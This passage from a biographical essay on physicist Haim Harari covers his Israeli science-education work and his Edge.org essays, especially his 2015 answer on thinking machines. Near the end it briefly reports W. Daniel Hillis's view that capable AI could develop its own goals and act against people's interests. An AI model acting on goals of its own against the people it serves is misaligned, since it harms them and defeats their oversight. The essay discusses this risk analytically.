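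Witnesses outside the ministry saw benefits. An army planning officer said that recruits for high-tech work were much better than before, though he was so short of mechanics that he was training literature and history graduates to repair half-tracks. The head of Amal, a network of technological schools, described 1994 to 1998 as a period of great flourishing, mainly thanks to Tomorrow 98, and called what followed intolerable. Both were giving impressions, and the army was also benefiting from the general spread of computers. Orlev, who had sat on Harari's panel as the ministry's director-general, was not a hostile critic, but his committee concluded that the ministry had not completed the plan and asked for the money to finish it within two years.

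The new junior high subject produced some unusual lessons. Project Rehovot, which the Weizmann Institute ran in four local schools, had pupils research a question of their own and build an exhibit about it (Weizmann Institute, 1999). One boy used a model made from a Pringles tube to compare lenses. But the project began only in the 1997–98 school year, when the plan was supposed to be nearly complete.

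Later signs are discouraging. In 2003 two Knesset committees held a joint session with "another failure" by Israeli pupils in international tests on the agenda. Some years afterwards Shimshon Shoshani, a former director-general of the ministry who had worked with Harari on the lottery centres, complained that middle-school curricula had not changed for almost twenty years (Hayadan, *The curriculum for middle schools has not changed for almost twenty years*). If he was right about science, the new syllabus had made little difference in classrooms. The test results are weaker evidence about Tomorrow 98, because many other things affect them and the reform reached schools unevenly.

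Tomorrow 98 was one of many plans that Israeli governments have commissioned from outside experts. Blass, in *Twelve Years of the National Task Force for the Advancement of Education*, argues that such panels cannot do a ministry's operational planning, and that a plan for something as large as a school system must be made within the system or with its full cooperation. Harari seems to have understood this, since he had asked for Orlev to be on the panel. Orlev's presence helped while the ministry's leaders supported the plan, but it did not protect the plan once those leaders changed.

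### The Davidson Institute

By the early 1990s the Weizmann campus was crowded with children. Moshe Rishpon, another of de-Shalit's students, had been running science clubs and camps there since 1964, and these drew as many as 20,000 young people a year. As president, Harari raised the money for a youth village with beds for 80 and for the Clore Garden of Science, an outdoor museum that Rishpon had proposed.

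The Weizmann Institute wanted to keep these activities without letting them compete with research and graduate teaching. So in 1999 Harari established the Davidson Institute of Science Education, a separate non-profit at the edge of the campus, with a $20 million gift from the Detroit businessman Bill Davidson. In 2007 it took over most of Weizmann's educational work outside the university level. Harari chaired its board from the start until November 2015.

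The Davidson Institute works with teachers, talented pupils, struggling or at-risk pupils, and the general public. It runs a four-week international summer school for gifted high-school graduates and a Hebrew science website. It also helps run the Science Mobile, a van of exhibits and equipment that visited 68 schools and about 8,000 pupils in one year around 2011. Harari's website lists more than 70 programmes and about 200 employees. WeizmannNow put the institute's total reach at more than 300,000 pupils and teachers a year. Such a total counts someone who attends one lecture the same as someone who comes every week for years, so it is a poor guide to how much people learn.

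### Science for everyone

Harari told WeizmannNow that the Rehovot Group had decided in the 1960s to aim at "the entire population" and not just at "the superstars". Tomorrow 98 had the same aim, as did MUTAV, a later programme that Harari presented to science teachers. MUTAV was a three-year course on science, technology and their effects on society for high-school pupils who do not choose an advanced science subject. Hemda is an exception, since it serves only pupils who do choose one. Harari received Israel's EMET Prize for education in 2004, and the citation praised his contribution to "imparting science to all students in the educational system".

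The group first met before Israel had a high-tech industry, and its members simply felt that everyone should understand some science. Harari later added an economic reason, alongside an argument about democracy that he developed in his Edge essays. In remarks on the website of the Israeli think tank INSS, titled *Prof. Haim Harari*, he says that growth in employment depends on scientific and technological education, but warns that this growth also widens the gap between people who have that education and people who do not. Perach does not specialise in science, but it addresses the same gap by working with the children most likely to be left behind.

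## The Edge essays and the 2015 answer on thinking machines

The literary agent John Brockman launched Edge.org in 1996 as the online version of the Reality Club, an informal group of intellectuals. Its members had met since 1981 in Chinese restaurants, artists' lofts and investment banks to present their work and challenge each other's, Brockman recalled in *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014). From 1998, he put one big question to leading thinkers every year, according to Scientific American's *What scientific idea is ready for retirement?*. He told The Observer that he wanted to provoke people "into thinking thoughts they normally might not have". The short answers appeared on the site and usually in a book. The 2018 question was the last, because Brockman had "run out of questions", according to Long Now's *Edge Question 02018* (2018).

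Harari's earliest known answer dates from January 2004, when the question was "What's your law?" It was online by 2 January, when a post about it appeared on the discussion site MetaFilter, *What is the Metafilter Law?* (2004).

That April, Harari gave a talk on terrorism and the Middle East to the advisory board of a large multinational corporation. He usually provided the board's scientific "entertainment", as he put it in *A View from the Eye of the Storm* (2004), but this time the chairman asked for his view of his own region. Someone leaked the text, and it spread by e-mail and in more than half a dozen languages, according to the publisher's description on Apple Books. Harari expanded it into a book of the same title, published in April 2005. He said he had no professional expertise on war and terrorism. Hornik, in *An Epidemic of Dysfunction*, thought any reader would learn from the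 book. Haas, in *Book Review*, also recommended it, above all for its account of how Israel's opponents use public relations to spread falsehoods.

The dates show that neither the talk nor the book can have brought Harari to Edge. There seems to be no published account of how he and Brockman met. Brockman's agency represented some contributors, but nothing shows that it represented Harari.

Harari answered the question every year from 2004 to 2015. In 2014 it was which scientific idea was ready for retirement. The other eleven were:

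| Year | Question | Harari's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | What's your law? | Three "laws", on science education, particle physics and scientific fads |
| 2005 | What do you believe is true even though you cannot prove it? | Electrons, neutrinos and quarks have parts |
| 2006 | What is your dangerous idea? | Democracy may be on its way out |
| 2007 | What are you optimistic about? | Humankind does the right things in the end |
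| 2008 | What have you changed your mind about? | Clear and simple ideas need not be provable or well defined |
| 2009 | What will change everything? | Technology will at last change education |
| 2010 | How is the Internet changing the way you think? | Shorter messages, less need to know facts, new ways to learn |
| 2011 | What scientific concept would improve everybody's cognitive toolkit? | "The edge of the circle", where opposite extremists meet |
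| 2012 | What is your favourite deep, elegant or beautiful explanation? | The next level of fundamental matter |
| 2013 | What should we be worried about? | Technology may endanger democracy |
| 2015 | What do you think about machines that think? | People who think like machines are the greater worry |

Several of these return to the idea behind the rishon model. In *What's Your Law?* (2004), Harari stated as a law that electrons, quarks and neutrinos all consist of the same smaller objects. In *What Do You Believe Is True Even Though You Cannot Prove It?* (2005), he conceded that there was "absolutely no experimental evidence" for this. He also complained that string theory had not explained a single measured number in more than twenty years, an objection that applies equally to his own model. Another of his laws was that every discovery begins with one person or a few, so majority opinion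 among scientists is no proof of truth. That is correct, but it does little to support any particular minority view, since most mistaken ideas also begin with a few people.

### Democracy on its way out

When Edge asked for dangerous ideas in 2006, Harari suggested that future historians might regard democracy as "a one-century episode". He argued that trade and instant communication were eroding the boundaries between countries, and that if this continued, the whole planet would become one political unit. Opponents of democracy would be a growing majority in it, because democratic nations had little or no population growth while undemocratic ones "multiply fast". Within democracies, too, the least educated families were growing fastest. Economic power increasingly came from knowledge, so the largest groups would have the least economic power. He thought upward mobility had kept this imbalance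 tolerable within countries, but doubted that it could do so for the whole world.

His premises were too sweeping. In 2006, India, the largest democracy, was adding more than 15 million people a year, while Russia's population was shrinking. States have not merged into one either, and in 2016 the United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union. His prediction has held up better than his reasoning. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, found that more countries lost freedom than gained it in every year from 2006 to 2024. But elected leaders caused much of that decline by weakening the courts and the press, which Harari's argument about world population does not explain.

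Harari saw two possible solutions, a worldwide revolution in education or a search for a better and equally just system. He discussed the first in *At Last* (2009), where he called the knowledge gap between societies a threat to democracy. He had spent much of his career trying to narrow the same gap in Israel. Predictions about computers in schools had failed for thirty years, but he thought change was finally coming, partly because people who had grown up with a computer at home were becoming teachers. In *The Evolutionary Ability of Humankind To Do the Right Things* (2007), he was also hopeful about education, but expected people to try "all possible mistakes" first. He blamed short-sightedness, especially among elected politicians.

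Harari joked at the end of his 2006 answer that, since almost all of that year's dangerous ideas concerned politics and society, "perhaps science is not so dangerous, after all." In *Technology May Endanger Democracy* (2013), he gave seven reasons to worry about what science had made possible.

1. Problems such as pensions, education and the environment take decades to unfold, while instant popularity ratings push politicians to react every few months.
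2. Twitter, which then allowed 140 characters, favours slogans over arguments.
3. Most senior decision makers cannot follow a simple scientific or quantitative argument, although more and more decisions depend on one.
4. Television helps charming candidates win office, but charm is no help in governing.
5. Demands for transparency prevent officials from discussing unusual ideas frankly.
6. People carry freedoms to extremes, for instance by demanding equal time for creationism and evolution.
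7. Communications cross borders but laws do not. Germany bans Holocaust denial, yet a satellite broadcast from Iran can reach every German home.

Harari acknowledged that all seven problems were old but argued that technology had made them worse. He offered no measurements and no remedy beyond letting democracy adapt. His first and third points are the most persuasive, and both fit his experience as a public official who had to plan decades ahead on a yearly government budget. His fifth point omits the harm secrecy can do. Globes had to file a freedom of information request to learn what the Weizmann Institute earned in royalties, which public money had helped generate.

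The second point goes back to *Harmful One-Liners, an Ocean of Facts and Rewired Minds* (2010). Harari argued that short messages breed extremism, because "the theory of evolution is wrong" fits into one sentence, while real science needs long essays full of qualifications. In *The Edge of the Circle* (2011), he added that opposite extremes often lead to the same result. For example, income tax rates of 0 per cent and 100 per cent both raise nothing, the second because nobody would bother to earn. In his remarks for the INSS, he called the habit of seeing only two extremes the "binary syndrome". But "vaccines do not cause autism" is almost as short as the false claim it denies, and two of Harari's own three laws of 2004 are single sentences. Short messages do leave out evidence and qualifications, but that does not mean they favour extremists, and Harari gave no data to show that they do.

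### Common sense and logic

The 2015 essay also draws on Harari's answer to Edge's 2008 question, which asked contributors what they had changed their minds about. Harari no longer believed that anything clear and simple must also be provable, or at least well defined. For example, a strange glow in the night sky might be a meteorite or a spaceship full of little green men. Usually nobody can rigorously prove either, but scientists still know which is far more likely. Similarly, the physicist Richard Feynman defined energy as the quantity that is conserved. Harari thought any lawyer, mathematician or accountant would laugh at this definition, though energy is among the most useful concepts in science. He concluded that common sense has as much place in research as logic, and that asking the right question matters at least as much as solving a well-posed problem.

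The contrast with logic is less sharp than he made it. The judgement about the glow follows a standard rule of probability, Bayes' theorem:

odds after seeing the glow = odds before × (probability of the glow if it is a meteorite ÷ probability of the glow if it is a spaceship)

Even if both would produce the same glow, so that the ratio is 1, the meteorite remains the better explanation because meteorites are common and nobody has ever confirmed an alien spaceship. The hard part is choosing sensible starting odds, which takes experience of the world. But a machine can apply the rule, and it can in principle learn the odds from data. Harari's example therefore does not show that machines cannot have common sense, and he did not claim in 2015 that they cannot.

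### People who think like machines

In the introduction to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Brockman mentioned the philosopher Nick Bostrom's concept of superintelligence and the physicist Stephen Hawking's recent warning that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He published 186 responses, about 131,500 words in all.

Harari began *Thinking about People Who Think like Machines* (2015) by saying that machines obviously think in many ways, since they process things and make decisions and choices. For him, the real question was whether they can think like people, so that someone who sees only the results cannot tell a machine from a human. The mathematician Alan Turing had proposed a test of this kind in 1950.

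Harari then turned to the fear that thinking machines might control the world. He was "not sure that this is a valid fear" and worried more about a world led by people who think like machines. His argument has four steps:

1. Machines excel at deduction. Given well-defined axioms, they can follow a chain of logical steps faster and more accurately than any human.
2. Common sense and the ability to ask meaningful questions are "so far, the prerogative of humans". People draw on intuition, emotion, empathy, experience and culture to connect facts that seem unrelated.
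3. Society increasingly follows strict logic even when it starts from false premises or leads to absurd results. Harari saw this in laws, regulations, investment products and political dogma. Religious extremism, he wrote, has always worked this way, by deriving harsh consequences from absurd axioms.
4. The gap between human and machine thinking can therefore close in two ways. Machines can acquire common sense, or people can give it up. In the second case we get "machines that think like people" from the wrong direction.

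He wanted people to reverse the trend and to teach machines, "slowly and wisely", to benefit from human common sense.

Harari's best example comes from a school textbook. The original says that from the top of a mountain "you can see for approximately 100 miles", and someone converting it to metric units wrote "approximately 160.934 km". The arithmetic is correct, but the original figure was accurate to perhaps ten miles, and the new one implies accuracy to the metre. Anyone who had thought about what "approximately" means would have written 160. In another example, a rule meant to improve access for disabled people forbids the owner of an old building to make a bathroom accessible unless the building also gets a new lift, which cannot be installed.

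A third example works against him. He thought it absurd that a school should need a parent's consent before giving a teenager an aspirin. But aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness, in children and teenagers recovering from flu or chickenpox, and doctors generally advise against it at that age. The rule reflects medical knowledge that a sensible adult may not have. Harari gave no way to tell rules like this from the foolish ones that also offend common sense.

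### Testing the argument

Harari offered no evidence that people had come to think more mechanically. Inflexible rules are much older than computers. The sociologist Max Weber compared bureaucracy to a machine in the early twentieth century and thought its predictability was an advantage. Rules that prevent officials from making exceptions for deserving cases also prevent them from favoring their friends.

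The essay also treats two opposite failings as one. The official who blocks the bathroom applies a rule too rigidly, and so thinks like a machine in the sense of Harari's first step. Harari also described a very smart person who reaches a conclusion in a split second, between dozens of e-mails and tweets, and signs a petition on an unfamiliar subject. That person uses too little logic to be thinking like a machine in that sense, and Harari himself wrote that a moderately intelligent machine that first analysed the relevant information would do no worse.

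Harari feared machine control less than he worried about people, but he gave no reason to think that fear was unfounded. Both dangers can be real, and each could make the other worse. For example, people who have stopped questioning a system's output are less likely to notice when the system goes wrong.

Other contributors took the risk from machines seriously. In *I Think, Therefore AI* (2015), the computer scientist W. Daniel Hillis compared thinking machines to governments and corporations. People designed these organisations to serve them, but the designs were imperfect and the organisations developed their own goals. They still do a great deal of good, and people could not feed themselves without them. Hillis expected thinking machines to be "like that, only more so". They would be powerful enough to hurt people, would not always act in people's interests, and would be able to design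 still smarter machines. He therefore considered giving them human values the most important design problem of all time.

In light of Hillis's comparison, Harari's examples support the fear he set aside. The building code was meant to help disabled people, but officials enforced its wording at the expense of its purpose. If people cannot write a bathroom rule that reliably has the effect they intend, they have good reason to worry about the instructions they give a machine more capable than they are.

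The writer Nicholas Carr held a view closer to Harari's. In his answer, which he also posted on his blog Rough Type (2015), he dismissed the idea of a robot uprising but thought that software unable to question its own actions was already dangerous. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital switched on a new program with a hidden bug. It made more than four million deals, including $7 billion in erroneous trades, before programmers diagnosed the fault 45 minutes later. This is an example of Harari's strict logic from a false premise, carried out by a machine too fast for humans to keep up.

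Harari seems not to have returned to the subject after his 2015 answer. The *Science and Technology* page of his Weizmann Institute website lists his talks and essays up to March 2019, and none of the later ones is about artificial intelligence. Newspapers often quote a different Harari on AI, the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

### Common sense in 2026

Harari was right to write "so far". Others were less cautious in 2015. The historian of ideas Noga Arikha doubted that anyone could ever reproduce the embodied, emotional side of human thought (Arikha, *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?*, 2015). Even the founders of the AI company DeepMind, answering the same question, expected human-level AI to take "a generation of talented researchers".

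Machines have since acquired much of what Harari thought they lacked. If asked to convert the textbook's sentence, his best example, a current language model would normally write "about 160 kilometres", which the human converter failed to do.

Rounding a distance sensibly is only a small part of what Harari meant. He was thinking of people who decide whether a rule makes sense in a particular case and who ask questions nobody has given them. An exam cannot test the second ability, because the examiners choose the questions.

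### Are people becoming more like machines?

If machines have gained common sense, the gap between them and people has narrowed as Harari hoped. There is some evidence that people are also becoming more like machines, at least in how they speak and write.

*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura et al., 2025) covers about 360,000 academic talks on YouTube and 770,000 podcast episodes. It reports that speakers' use of words that ChatGPT uses more than people do, such as "delve" and "meticulous", rose abruptly after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Some of the talks may have followed scripts that ChatGPT helped to write, but this is less likely for conversational podcasts. The study shows that people are picking up vocabulary from machines, as they always have from what they read and hear, but someone who says "delve" does not necessarily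 reason differently.

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that comes closer to testing reasoning. The researchers divided 54 people from Boston-area universities into three equal groups, who wrote short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help, while electrodes recorded their brain activity. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users had trouble quoting from the essay they had just handed in, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. The ChatGPT users also showed the weakest connections between brain regions, and their essays on a given topic were more alike. The groups were small, and people can be expected to remember less of a text they did not fully write. The experiment cannot show whether regular use of ChatGPT weakens judgement over the years.

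Both studies give some support to Harari's worry but not to his explanation. He expected people to become more rigidly logical, but the ChatGPT users let the program do part of their thinking. They were more like his example of a person who signs petitions in a hurry than the official with a rule book.
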